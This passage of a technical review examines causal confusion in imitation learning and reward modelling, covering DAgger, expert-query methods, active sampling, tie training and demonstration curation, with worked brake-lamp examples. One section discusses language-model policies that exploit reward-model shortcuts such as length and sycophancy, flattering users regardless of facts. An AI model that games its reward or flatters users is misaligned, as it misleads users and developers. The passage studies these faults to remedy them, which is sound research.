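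The form of the input also affected which feature a model relied on. The models in the table received each cube's size and colour as numbers. A standard model trained on camera images of the picking task alone ranked only 16.7 per cent of colour-swapped comparisons correctly, so it was mostly relying on colour. On a task in which the robot pulls the larger cube, the figure was 5.3 per cent. Colour is presumably much easier than size to read from an image.

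More varied tasks helped the standard model. Its accuracy on picking was still 16.7 per cent with two image-based tasks, but rose to 53.3 per cent with four. The larger cube was red in two of the four tasks and blue in the other two, so one rule about size could replace several rules about colour. The total number of comparisons also doubled, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

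### What the stated reasons added

The strict method's advantage on the picking task grew from 16 points with 200 comparisons to 22 points with 2,000. The standard model was trained on the same pairs of trajectories, so the gain came from the reasons given for each pair. Those reasons distinguish "larger" from "red" even when size and color always vary together in the cubes.

Whether the reason helps depends on how it is used in training. Training the model to predict the reason as an additional output helped very little with 1,000 comparisons, because a model can predict the reason and still base its reward on colour. In the strict method, removing the constraint on the remainder lowered average accuracy after the colour swap from 87.2 to 72.6 per cent.

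Labellers may not need to explain every choice. When only a quarter of the 1,000 comparisons came with reasons, the strict method ranked 78.3 per cent of swapped picking comparisons correctly, compared with 82.0 per cent when all of them did. Replacing the single sentence with 16 phrasings raised the figure to 86.7 per cent, so the method didn't depend on one wording.

These reasons came from a program that knew exactly why each trajectory had won. People may give the wrong reason or mention only the most obvious one. Hwang and colleagues partly addressed this with another set of tasks, in which a robot pushes a puck and the program sometimes names a secondary reason. The background colour matched the label in training. After the researchers swapped the backgrounds, standard models trained on a single task ranked 23.3 and 11.3 per cent of comparisons correctly on two tasks, while the looser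 version of their method reached 79.3 and 90.0 per cent. The looser version does better than the strict one here because the trajectories differ in more than the stated reason.

A secondary reason is still a true one, but a labeller who unconsciously favours red cubes and sincerely explains the choice by their size would give the method a false reason. Finding out how common this is would require tests with human labellers.

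### Length and sycophancy in language models

The best-known spurious cues in preference data for language models are length and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users regardless of the facts). *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* lists long-windedness, an agreeable tone and sycophancy among the features that let a policy earn high rewards without doing what its developers want. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) still treats length and sycophancy as weaknesses of standard reward models.

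A reward model's bias toward length or style may come from the language model it is built on, as well as from the comparisons. Developers usually build a reward model by adding a small scoring layer to a language model that they have already fine-tuned. That language model already represents length and style, so the scoring layer can easily pick up these features. This may be why reward models exaggerate the modest tendency for longer responses to win in open preference datasets.

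Whether more comparisons would help depends on why labellers choose long or agreeable answers. If they like longer answers, length is a cause of their choices, and a reward model that rewards length has correctly learned their preference. More comparisons from the same people would make the estimate of that preference more precise. The problem is then that labellers' choices differ from what developers want, which isn't causal confusion in the strict sense.

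Moya and colleagues blur the distinction between a spurious feature and one that labellers actually prefer. To show how a spurious feature arises, they give the example of labellers who prefer the longer of two equally good answers. But such labellers violate their assumption that changing the length leaves preferences unchanged. Their formula still applies to these data, because it depends only on the averages and correlations, but the reward for length that it predicts then reflects a preference the labellers really have.

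Labellers may instead care only about quality, with long answers winning because they tend to be more complete. Comparisons that include short but complete answers, or long but incomplete ones, would then show that labellers value completeness rather than length. If the data contains both kinds of answer, collecting more comparisons should gradually reduce the reward model's bias towards length, provided that it can represent completeness. If the language model that wrote the responses almost never produces such answers, a larger sample will still contain few of them.

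Sycophancy is harder to correct, because agreeing with the user and being accurate coincide whenever the user is right. Only comparisons in which the user is wrong can separate the two, and they help only if the labeller recognises the error. Users who judge answers to their own questions may not recognise it, because they hold the mistaken belief themselves. Many of the most informative comparisons may therefore be mislabelled, however much data is collected.

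A reader commenting on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* described a case where labels reflect how good an answer looks at a quick glance, which correlates strongly with how good it is. The quick impression is the best predictor of those labels, so we should expect a reward model to learn it. More careful judgements would move the reward closer to real quality, but the team agreed that their method can't take a model beyond the best judgement available.

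The experiments above don't show directly whether larger preference sets have reduced length bias or sycophancy. Those that increased the number of comparisons used simulated robots or artificial features, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's tests on ordinary text changed the mix of comparisons instead of their number. A direct test for length bias would be to train reward models on growing samples of one preference dataset, then have them score pairs of answers with the same content but different lengths. For sycophancy, the pairs would have to include answers to users with mistaken beliefs, and somebody other than those users would have to check which answer was right.

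## Asking the expert about chosen situations

People who label preference data rarely see two answers with the same content but different lengths unless somebody writes such a pair on purpose. Similarly, drivers rarely meet a hazard just as their brake lamp fails. In the earlier example of a recorder that stored its images late, the lamp was lit in every frame that showed a hazard and in no others, so four different policies fitted the recordings perfectly.

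We could identify which of the four policies is right by asking the driver whether to brake in the two situations missing from the recordings, a hazard with a dark lamp and a clear road with a lit lamp. Each policy implies a different pair of answers. A query is therefore most useful in a situation where the remaining explanations predict different actions, and the hard part is finding such situations.

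### DAgger step by step

In DAgger, the method of Ross and colleagues, the learner's own mistakes determine which situations the expert is asked about. The expert first performs the task, and the learner trains a policy on the recording. That policy then performs the task, and the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reaches. These situations and answers join the dataset, and the learner trains a new policy on everything collected so far. After a set number of these rounds, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation. The expert can also control some of the steps in early rounds, so that a poor policy doesn't fill the dataset with situations that a better one would never reach.

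The car with the faulty hazard sensor shows what this adds. The sensor was wrong in 3 per cent of frames, and only 15 per cent of alarms with a dark lamp were genuine, so the most accurate clone never started braking. Now suppose this clone drives for 100,000 frames, hazards come and go as before, and the expert labels every frame. Because the car never brakes, the lamp stays dark throughout. These are the frames with an alarm and a dark lamp:

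| Source | Expert would brake | Expert would not brake | Share braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's own driving | 485 | 2,685 | 15% |
| Clone's driving, labelled by the expert | 9,700 | 2,700 | 78% |
| Both together | 10,185 | 5,385 | 65% |

The next policy brakes in this situation. Its choices elsewhere stay the same, so it now brakes exactly when the sensor reports a hazard and agrees with the expert in 97 per cent of frames.

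Further rounds can undo the repair. Once the car brakes at every alarm, a dark lamp means that the sensor reported nothing one frame earlier, and only 22 per cent of alarms with a dark lamp are genuine. After three more drives, the share in the combined data falls to 48 per cent and the next policy again fails to brake. The developer therefore can't just keep the last policy. Ross and colleagues prove a guarantee for the best policy in the sequence, and for one picked at random from the sequence before each run, but not necessarily for the last one.

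### Why labels on the learner's own states lower the bound

Over T steps, cloning can add up to T²ε to the expert's task loss. A policy with error rate ε on the states it reaches itself adds at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add if the expert then takes over. The proof of the second bound uses runs in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert finishes the task. Letting the learner act for one more step changes a single action, in a state that the learner itself reached. This adds at most u, and only if the learner and the expert would act differently there. T such changes turn an expert run into a learner run, and the two disagree at an average rate of ε, so the total added loss is at most uTε.

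This argument depends on a low ε on the learner's own states, which DAgger achieves using a result from online learning. In each round, the current policy determines the states in the next batch. A training method has "no regret" if its average loss over many rounds approaches the loss of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Retraining on all the data so far has this property for suitable loss functions. If the average loss is low, at least one policy in the sequence has a low loss on the states it produced. The number of rounds this takes grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task.

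The error also cannot fall below that of the best policy in hindsight. In the example, that policy is wrong in about 3 per cent of frames because of the sensor, which more labels would not improve. If one mistake can ruin the whole run, u is as large as T and the bound is no better than the one for cloning. The loss functions in the proof are strongly convex, which the losses of neural networks generally are not.

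Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In one, Super Tux Kart, a person steered around a track that floats in space. Adding more of their laps to the training data didn't improve the cloned policy, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. DAgger used one lap per round, or about 1,000 labelled images, and after 15 rounds its policy never fell off the track. At five labels a second, the 15 rounds amount to about 50 minutes of steering.

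In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program, and more of its demonstrations didn't help the clone either. Mario often got stuck against obstacles. Ross and colleagues attributed this to missing situations, since the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. But the clone's inputs also included Mario's last six actions, so it may have kept running into the obstacle partly because it had been running. After 20 rounds, DAgger's policy covered about 3,000 units of stages roughly 4,250 units long. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, and the expert's labels would help with both problems.

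The main drawback is the number of answers the expert must give. Guo and colleagues describe DAgger as a general but expensive remedy. *GABRIL* (2025), which instead uses recordings of where the expert looked, calls querying the expert at every time step "prohibitively expensive".

### One network for every candidate graph

To save queries, de Haan and colleagues ask the expert only about situations that help distinguish between causal graphs. They train one network to cover all 2ⁿ candidate graphs, because training a separate policy for each would quickly become impossible as n grows.

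For each training example, the program draws a random list G of n zeros and ones and blanks out every input marked 0. The network receives the remaining inputs and G, and learns to predict the expert's action from them. Fixing G after training gives the policy for that graph.

The program then runs a mixture of these policies and scores every state x that it reaches:

D(x) = E_G[ KL( π_G(x) ‖ π_mix(x) ) ]

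Here π_G is the policy for graph G, π_mix is the average of all the policies, and KL is the divergence between their action probabilities. The score is high in states where the choice of inputs strongly affects the action. The expert answers only for the states with the highest scores.

In the brake example with a lamp that lags by one frame, there are two inputs and four graphs. If the network fits the recordings exactly, the policies brake with these probabilities:

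| Situation | Policy with no inputs | Lamp only | Hazard only, or both inputs | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard, dark lamp | 10% | 0.6% | 100% | 0.87 |
| Clear road, lit lamp | 10% | 95% | 0% | 0.64 |
| Hazard, lit lamp | 10% | 95% | 100% | 0.60 |
| Clear road, dark lamp | 10% | 0.6% | 0% | 0.05 |

The two situations we would have chosen by hand score highest. A hazard with a lit lamp scores almost as high, but mostly because of the policy with no inputs, which we already know from the recordings is poor, so a query there would be largely wasted. De Haan and colleagues tried a version that favours graphs fitting the demonstrations, but it helped only with the first few queries on MountainCar and not at all on Hopper.

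Once the expert has answered, the program repeatedly draws a graph and measures how badly that graph's policy predicts the answers, which is the graph's loss. It then fits a formula to the losses and uses the weights to make graphs with lower losses more probable. The formula needs only one weight per input and a constant, even when there are billions of graphs. At the end, the program returns the most probable graph.

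Suppose the expert answers for the two highest-scoring situations. Across the four graphs, including the hazard lowers the average loss per answer by 2.6, and including the lamp raises it by 1.4. The program keeps the hazard and drops the lamp, although the policy with both inputs predicts the two answers as well as the policy with the hazard alone.

### Fewer queries under stronger assumptions

On MountainCar and Hopper, the method identified the correct graph and earned more reward than DAgger with far fewer queries. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. The targeted queries closed only part of the gap between a policy with the planted cue and one without it.

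The comparison gives the targeted method an advantage, because the researchers had added the previous action as a separate input, so the right graph was certain to be among the candidates. MountainCar has three inputs and therefore eight candidate graphs, and Hopper has 14 inputs and 16,384. DAgger did not use such a list, and many of its queries would have corrected faults unrelated to the cue. The difference in query counts partly reflects the value of that prior knowledge.

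Expert queries were ineffective on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suspect that agreement with the expert is a poor proxy for reward. In Pong, for example, a wrong move may not matter while the ball is far away, but the same move loses the point as the ball arrives. Both mistakes lower the agreement count equally. Choosing the graph by the reward its policy earned in the game worked better.

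The method also needs inputs that each describe one thing. To test this, the researchers rotated MountainCar's three inputs, so that each new input was a blend of position, speed and previous action. Switching off any one of them removes some information about all three. With 20 queries, the rotation lowered the reward from −140 to −165. For images, the researchers first had to train another network to compress each frame into 30 or 50 numbers that they hoped would each describe one thing.

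*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* disputes the need for such disentangled inputs and notes that they are hard to learn in practice. But its method assumes that each dimension of the observation describes the same part of the scene at every time step, which isn't true of raw pixels from a moving camera.

### How many experiments a causal graph takes

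Suppose we record whether a pedestrian steps into the road, whether a car brakes and whether the car behind it brakes. The pedestrian influences both drivers, and the second driver also reacts to the first car. Every pair of variables is correlated, even when we hold the third fixed, so the records fit all six causal orderings equally well.

On a test track, researchers could make the first car brake at random. The second car still responds to the first car and to the pedestrian, so an arrow runs from each of them to the second car. The pedestrian's presence no longer correlates with the first car's braking, so either the pedestrian normally causes that braking or the two have no direct link. The researchers could then send out a dummy pedestrian at random. If the first car brakes more often when the dummy appears, the last arrow runs from the pedestrian to the first car.

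Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, work out how the number of experiments needed grows with the number of variables. If each experiment can randomise only one variable, N variables take N − 1 experiments in the worst case. If each experiment can randomise any number of variables independently, log₂(N) + 1 experiments, rounded down, are enough. For 1,024 variables, this reduces the number from 1,023 to 11.

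Fewer experiments are needed because each one can test many pairs of variables at once. Each pair needs an experiment that randomises exactly one of its variables, to show whether that one influences the other. It also needs an experiment that randomises neither or only the other one, because randomising a variable hides whatever normally influences it. With four variables, A, B, C and D, one experiment could randomise A and B, and another A and C. For every pair, at least one of these experiments randomises exactly one member. But both randomise A, so they can't show what influences A. Records made without any intervention fill that gap, which brings the total to three.

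These figures are numbers of experiments, not samples. Eberhardt and colleagues assume that every experiment reveals exactly which variables are independent, which in practice takes a lot of data. They also assume there are no hidden common causes or feedback.

To imitate the expert, the learner only has to know which inputs influence the expert's action, not the full causal graph. By the reasoning behind de Haan's Proposition 1, a single experiment that sets every input independently and at random would be enough to identify them. That experiment might still take thousands of queries. With many inputs, most of the resulting scenes would also be absurd, and a person could hardly give a sensible answer about, for example, a parked car moving at 90 kilometres an hour.

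### Asking for new comparisons

The nearest equivalent of DAgger for reward models is to ask about behaviour that the current reward model has encouraged. Tien and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment with a simulated labeller. They trained a reward model on existing comparisons, optimised a policy against it, and sampled ten trajectories from that policy. The labeller then compared the new trajectories with each other and with all the old ones. The researchers added these comparisons to the dataset, briefly retrained the reward model and the policy, and repeated the process for 50 rounds.

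The reward model's test error stayed very low, but the policy performed poorly. This is surprising if we expect labels on the learner's own behaviour to expose its mistakes. The training schedule may partly explain the result. Each round only fine-tuned the existing reward model for ten passes through the data, whereas DAgger trains a policy to fit everything collected so far. The ten new trajectories also came from one policy, so comparing them probably revealed little. The experiment shows that asking about new behaviour isn't always enough, but it doesn't test questions chosen to distinguish between particular explanations.

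*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) tests chosen questions, although all the behaviour comes from existing recordings. In some of its simulated tasks, an agent walks to a goal while carrying a glass of water. The water ripples as the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the recorded agents usually go straight to the goal and stop there, calm water is a good sign of success, and a reward model can learn to reward calm water rather than arrival at the goal.

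Their method, IMPEC, keeps a ranked list of recordings. It picks the next recording whose rank it estimates would most reduce the uncertainty in the reward model, then finds that rank by repeatedly halving the list. If there are no ties, six questions are enough to place a recording in a list of 63, and its position then shows how it compares with all 63. Chen and colleagues compared IMPEC with ordinary preference learning and with two standard ways of choosing pairs. One picks the pair whose answer is expected to be most informative, and the other picks the pair that should rule out the most reward functions. The table gives the average true reward over five runs.

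| Task | Ordinary | IMPEC | Most informative pair | Most functions ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 12.90 | 18.13 | 7.33 | 14.66 |
| Moving obstacles | 7.17 | 11.78 | 5.34 | 4.06 |
| Lava | 8.70 | 17.65 | 13.33 | 9.75 |
| Lava, goal moves | 3.51 | 7.21 | 3.60 | 4.66 |
| Fetch a key | 10.60 | 11.52 | 9.93 | 10.80 |
| Go to a door | 1.58 | 1.67 | 1.55 | 1.68 |

IMPEC did best on five of the six tasks, though Chen and colleagues call the statistical evidence "not particularly strong". The two standard methods were often indistinguishable from ordinary learning. Differences between runs came mainly from how often a reward model learned the spurious goal, so an average of 12.90 can come from a mix of good runs and complete failures.

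IMPEC changes both the choice of recording and how many comparisons each answer implies, and the table doesn't separate their effects. The ranked list may matter more, since picking informative pairs didn't reliably help by itself. The list also makes mistakes more harmful, because one wrong answer can put a recording in the wrong half and corrupt many of the implied comparisons. Chen and colleagues kept noise fairly low and acknowledge that IMPEC may be sensitive to it.

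Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that language model developers should move from passively collecting data to targeted interventions, in which they systematically vary features of a response to find out which ones affect the labeller's choice. A developer could shorten an answer without removing any content and ask labellers to compare the two versions. If they choose the shorter version half the time, length has no effect on their choices for that kind of answer. This editing is difficult because shortening an answer may also make it clearer or less polite.

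### Choosing among answers already recorded

Sometimes the informative cases are already in the dataset but are so rare that training hardly uses them. *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Gupta, Rudner and colleagues, 2023) covers this problem in offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed dataset of actions and the rewards that followed. The method trains several networks to estimate the value of each action, and draws a case more often when the networks disagree about it. Another version draws cases more often when they have a large prediction error.

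One test used a simple traffic simulation in which a tile in the corner turned yellow whenever the vehicle in front stopped. Following the tile gave the right action in 98 per cent of the data, but an agent at the front of the queue had to follow the traffic light instead. With ordinary sampling, an agent that saw the tile took four times as many training steps to learn the task as one that didn't. With active sampling, an agent that saw the tile learned about as quickly as if the tile weren't there.

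In a maze task, 6,000 recorded episodes had the goal in the top right corner and 200 had it in a random place. Active sampling matched the best performance of ordinary sampling in half the training steps, but its final performance was similar. In the driving game Enduro, with the previous action drawn on the screen, active sampling raised the final reward by about 40 per cent. It also did better with 70 per cent of the data than ordinary sampling did with all of it.

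Gupta and colleagues tried 20 Atari games. The planted action did harm in only a few of them, and they chose Enduro because the harm there was consistent. The results therefore show how to repair a known fault more efficiently, but they don't measure how common the fault is. The results also support Spencer's view that some apparent causal confusion comes from limited training, since ordinary sampling eventually overcame the effect of the yellow tile too.

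Choosing among recorded samples is not an intervention. If the recordings lacked the few episodes in which the agent reached a red light at the front of the queue, no sampling scheme could recover them. Sampling also cannot remove hidden confounding. In the earlier example of the robot with a wind-deflected compass, following the compass was the most accurate policy under every weighting of the recordings.

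### Situations that an uncertainty score misses

Several networks can be wrong in the same way. Suppose we train ten networks on the frames in which the hazard and the lamp always agree, and all ten learn to follow the lamp. All ten will then choose not to brake when shown a hazard with a dark lamp. Because they agree, the program doesn't ask the expert about the one situation that would expose the fault.

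De Haan's network avoids this by learning to act both with and without the lamp, but that works only for inputs that someone has supplied as separate variables. Gupta and colleagues found that samples chosen using ten networks led to faster learning than samples chosen using three. More networks give a better estimate of disagreement, but they don't help if they all rely on the same cue.

A large prediction error can also mislead because it may be impossible to reduce. With the faulty hazard sensor, the errors are largest in frames where the sensor was wrong, and no policy with those inputs could get these frames right. A program that samples by error would keep sampling them. Gupta and colleagues list such irreducible errors as a problem for future work.

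In much recent robot research, a human operator decides when to step in, as in the correction method of Guo and colleagues. Operators usually step in when they see a mistake, so they have no reason to correct a robot that does the right thing because of the wrong cue. Guo and colleagues also describe newer systems that learn from imperfect takeovers or, like UniIntervene, let an agent make most of the takeovers. An agent that relies on the same cue as the robot would miss the mistakes that cue causes.

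### Unfamiliar questions and dangerous states

An expert's answer to a strange question may not match what the expert would do in practice. A driver who labels frames while the learner steers can't feel how the car responds, and may recommend too much or too little correction. The question can also change what the driver believes. Someone who sees a lit brake lamp on a clear road might conclude that the car has detected something, and brake. The answer would then make the lamp look like a cause of braking, although the driver ordinarily ignores it.

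The usefulness of the expert's answers also depends on what the expert can observe. If the expert sees only the learner's camera images, their answers can't depend on a car horn or a tail light that the camera missed. This removes the hidden confounding, but the answers may be worse than the expert's normal driving. If the expert hears the horn but the learner doesn't, the learner can't learn when to react to it, however many answers it gets.

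De Haan and colleagues note that it may not be possible to put a human driver in the dangerous situations a half-trained policy would reach. In the sensor example, DAgger's useful labels came from a car that failed to brake for 500 hazards in a row, which is acceptable only in a simulator. The expert can answer from simulated or recorded scenes, but a simulator has to reproduce the relation between cue and cause well enough for the answers to apply to real driving.

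It is often safer to change the cue while the expert keeps control. In the test vehicles suggested earlier, for example, the brake lamp flickers at random while the driver brakes for real hazards as usual. This only works if someone already suspects the lamp, whereas DAgger can expose a harmful cue that nobody had thought of.

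## Remedies that need no new answers from the expert

Sometimes the expert is no longer available, or can't safely label the situations a half-trained policy reaches. If the recordings don't show which inputs to ignore, that information has to come from elsewhere. A developer can run candidate policies and see how well they perform, change the examples the policy learns from, or build an assumption about the expert's reasons into the model.

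### Letting the score choose the inputs

One version of de Haan and colleagues' search needs rewards instead of expert answers. It uses the same network and the same kind of formula with one weight per input. But it scores each choice of inputs by the total reward its policy earns in one episode, so nobody has to score individual actions.

The example with the faulty hazard sensor has two inputs and so four policies. We can score each policy by how often it does what the expert would do on the road.

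| Inputs | Behaviour on the road | Correct frames |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never brakes | 90% |
| Lamp only | Never starts braking | 90% |
| Sensor and lamp | Never starts braking | 90% |
| Sensor only | Brakes at every alarm | 97% |

On average, including the sensor raises the score by 3.5 points and including the lamp lowers it by 3.5, so the program keeps the sensor and drops the lamp. The recordings alone couldn't have justified that choice. The search shows that the clone drives better without the lamp, which is probably what the developer wanted to know, but it doesn't show whether the expert consulted the lamp.

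On MountainCar and Hopper, the search closed most of the gap caused by the planted cue within tens of episodes and settled on the correct inputs. For the Atari games, the search chose among the numbers in the compressed images. The resulting policies did as well on Pong and UpNDown as a clone trained on compressed images without the cue, and the search also improved the policy on Enduro. In Pong, randomising the rejected numbers and redrawing the image changed the planted digit but left the ball and paddles in place.

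The method assumes that someone can score an episode and that bad policies are safe to try. Blending MountainCar's inputs together lowered the method's reward after 30 episodes from −137 to −145, and harmed the version with expert queries more. The formula has only one weight per input, so it could misjudge an input that helps only in combination with another.

### Adversarial imitation

Adversarial imitation needs practice in the environment but no reward. The best-known version is GAIL, the classifier-based method from the maze experiments. Its classifier could easily detect a car that never starts braking. In the sensor example, it could use the difference in how often alarms occur with a dark lamp, which is 3.2 per cent of the expert's frames but 12.4 per cent of the clone's.

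On Hopper, de Haan and colleagues found no significant difference between GAIL's training curves with and without the planted action, so the cue seems to have done little harm. But GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes to match what their own search achieved in tens of episodes, and it never did better than chance on the Atari games. The comparison of episode counts favours the search, because the search uses the reward to choose among existing policies, while GAIL has to train a policy without access to the reward.

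### Reweighting with a simulator

ALICE, the method of Spencer and colleagues, combines the old recordings with a simulator. The policy described earlier detects the hazard perfectly but brakes only if the lamp is already lit. Hazards with a dark lamp make up 0.5 per cent of the recorded frames but 10 per cent of the frames on the policy's own drives. ALICE would use the simulator to measure this difference, then give each recorded frame of this kind 20 times as much weight in the next round of training.

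The new policy then visits different situations, so the weights go out of date. One solution is to train a separate policy for each time step, in order, because the situations at step t depend only on the policies for earlier steps, which are already trained. A more practical solution is to repeat the cycle, pool the losses from every round and keep the policy that does best in validation.

Spencer and colleagues prove that the simplest version of ALICE adds at most Tu(ε + γ) to the expert's cost, where T is the number of steps, u is the most that one mistake can add, and γ is the error in the estimated weights. This bound doesn't include the factor C from the bound for cloning, but ε is now the error after reweighting, which for the policy above is 10 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent. ALICE therefore helps only if retraining can reduce the reweighted error, which it can't do with the faulty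 sensor.

Another version compares the situations that follow the learner's actions with those in the recordings. The expert need not have visited every state the learner reaches, but the learner must always be able to get back to expert-like situations in a single step, which a car in a ditch can't do. Spencer and colleagues admit that this is often a very strong requirement.

The case for ALICE rests mostly on these proofs, because the main experiments report results only for plain cloning.

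### Choosing where the recording starts

In the middle of a recording, almost everything is correlated, because the same earlier events influenced the hazard, the lamp and the driver. The first frame is an exception if someone picks the starting situation at random. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses that frame to decide which inputs to remove.

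The expert demonstrates the task from random starting states, and the developer logs the true state as well as the learner's inputs. For each input, a program checks whether any state variable is statistically related both to that input in the first frame and to one of the expert's first few actions. If none is, the program removes the input. Suppose a coin flip decides whether each drive starts with a hazard. The hazard affects both the camera image and the driver's braking, so the program keeps the image. It removes the lamp because, in the first frame, the lamp shows what the car was doing before the recording began, which does not depend on the coin flip.

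Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited recordings, the program never removes an input that influences the expert. The proof assumes that the causal structure is the same at every time step, that the expert uses only inputs that reflect the true state, and that the expert reacts within a known number of steps. It also requires some technical conditions on the probabilities.

The guarantee works in only one direction, so the program can keep a harmful cue. For example, a pedestrian's shadow is related to the pedestrian from the first frame, so the program would keep the shadow even if the driver never looked at it. The method is almost ideally suited to removing past actions because a random start separates them from the current situation.

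In a test with a pole balanced on a cart, a coloured square in the image showed the previous action. The method did nearly as well as covering the square by hand. On a two-jointed arm, it did clearly better than plain cloning but worse than covering the square, probably because the compressed image still mixed the square with useful information.

This remedy requires the expert to give demonstrations from chosen starting positions, but not to label the learner's mistakes. A laboratory that already randomises its starting positions may have suitable data.

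### Adding pairs that should tie

The simplest change to preference data is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses labelled at random. The responses in each pair differ in something irrelevant, such as length, so a policy that favours length will do badly on these pairs.

We can add ties to the earlier example with two features, quality and length. If there are t ties for every ordinary comparison, and the responses in each tie differ by one unit of length, the reward for length becomes

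w_l = 2(μ_l − ρ · μ_q) / (1 + t − ρ²)

As before, μ_q and μ_l are the winner's average lead in quality and length, and ρ measures how closely the two go together. These are the results for the case in which length had earned as much reward as quality:

| Ties per comparison | Reward for quality | Reward for length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.05 |

With one tie per comparison and β at 0.1, optimisation favours a longer response over an equally good shorter one by odds of about 3 to 1 instead of 14 to 1. The reward for length never quite reaches zero. Its size depends on the proportion of ties, so a developer who doubles the comparisons has to double the ties too to keep it the same.

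In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues ask which ties to add when training on all of them would cost too much. Let m be the difference in reward that the existing policy gives to the two responses. With coin-flip labels, the average loss on a tie is

−½ [ log σ(m) + log σ(−m) ]

which is lowest when m is zero. The push that the tie gives to the weights on irrelevant features is (β/2) · tanh(m/2) · d, where d lists how the responses differ in those features. If the policy is already indifferent between the two responses, m is zero and the tie does nothing.

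A strong push can still go in an unhelpful direction, because the other training examples counteract it and the policy readjusts its weights on quality. Moya and colleagues therefore combine the push with the curvature of the training loss, which determines how far each weight moves, to predict how much each tie will reduce the policy's reliance on irrelevant features. For small changes the reductions add together, so the best k ties are those with the largest predicted reductions.

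Calculating these predictions exactly requires knowing the irrelevant features and the curvature. If the developer knows only m, and the differences between tied responses are normally distributed with the same pattern as in the ordinary comparisons, the expected reduction is proportional to m · tanh(m/2). So a simple rule is to choose the ties where the policy most strongly prefers one of two equally good responses. A tie with m = 2 should help about 300 times as much as one with m = 0.1.

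In simulations that met most of these assumptions, 100 ties chosen by the simple rule worked as well as about 300 random ones. Moya and colleagues also tried the rule on a language model that recommends hotels, again with the misleading correlations reversed for testing. With 500 ties, accuracy was 92.1 per cent using the rule and 74.6 per cent using random ties. In a task where the safer response usually contained more emojis, the figures were 68.4 and 59.3 per cent. Estimating the full predictions was not clearly better than the simple rule in the hotel task, and was worse in the emoji task.

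Making the ties requires a list of irrelevant features, although the selection rule doesn't. The researchers swapped seven hotel fields that they knew were irrelevant, and they deleted emojis. Ties are harder to make for ordinary text, because an edit may also remove something relevant. If an editor shortens an answer and cuts a warning that the reader needed, the coin-flip label teaches the model that the warning didn't matter. Moya and colleagues leave open how to make reliable ties for natural data.

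### Pairs built from a list of qualities

A developer may find it easier to say what makes an answer good than to list every cue that might mislead a reward model. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) use this idea in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. A language model names the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or relevance, and then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of them. The direction of the change determines which version is labeled better, so nobody has to compare the two.

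A rewrite that makes an answer clearer can also change other things, such as its length, and the reward model could learn from the pair that longer answers are better. Srivastava and colleagues therefore also take pairs of answers, attach an unrelated question to each pair, and label the pair a tie. Neither answer helps with the new question, so the longer one shouldn't win. They keep only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

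On RewardBench, which tests whether a model scores the better of two responses higher, the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter model rose from 81.2 to 87.8 per cent, compared with 82.5 per cent for an earlier augmentation method, RRM. The largest gains were in safety and reasoning, while accuracy on ordinary chat hardly changed. The new model also beat both alternatives on 21 of 23 tests that altered the inputs without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text.

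Some of the improvement may come from the knowledge of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which wrote the new pairs. Srivastava and colleagues still got 85.2 per cent when they repeated the experiment with the weaker Gemma-3-27B, but even that model is three times the size of the one they were training. The comparison between variants is more informative, because the same helper model produced the rewrites for all of them. Every variant that included ties did better than the one with only the quality rewrites.

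By their theorem, the error depends only logarithmically on the number of misleading features, which is encouraging because nobody knows how many there are. But the proof assumes that changing a quality doesn't change any misleading feature. The unrelated questions are meant to deal with cases where it does. They may not fully succeed, because a flexible reward model could ignore length when an answer is off topic and still reward length when the answer is relevant.

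The helper model's list of qualities is also a guess. If it includes agreeing with the user, the new pairs will teach sycophancy more efficiently than the old ones did.

### Tracing failures back to demonstrations

For robots, a developer can drop some of the demonstrations. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) estimates how each demonstration affected a policy's success, then removes the harmful ones or chooses the most useful from a new batch. Demonstrations can teach bad habits even when they show successful attempts, as all of those in the paper's datasets do.

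The developer runs the trained policy several times and scores each run as +1 for success or −1 for failure. For every action in those runs, an influence function estimates how much a given demonstration made that action more likely. The score of a demonstration is

average over runs of (R/H) · Σ influence on each action

where R is the result of the run and H its length. Demonstrations that encouraged the actions in successful runs get high scores, and those that encouraged the actions in failed runs get low ones. The formula comes from the same algebra that reinforcement learning uses to work out which changes to a policy would raise its expected reward.

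In one hypothetical dataset, most of the recorded cars had a working brake lamp and a few had a dead one. The clone drives through hazards without braking, and the recordings with a working lamp made it more likely to keep driving while the lamp was dark. Those recordings should get low scores, and recordings of drivers braking with a dead lamp should get high scores. Removing some of the low-scoring recordings would increase the share of frames that separate the hazard from the lamp.

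Agia and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on a simulated benchmark with less than a third of the data, and hardware experiments in which the method isolated spurious correlations. The benchmark result is probably better evidence that the method removes poor demonstrations than that it deals with spurious cues, because the largest gains came from datasets of mixed quality. The derivation predicts only the effect of giving one demonstration slightly more or less weight, so experiments are needed to show whether discarding two-thirds of a dataset works. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents the same technique as a way to diagnose a policy's failures during deployment.

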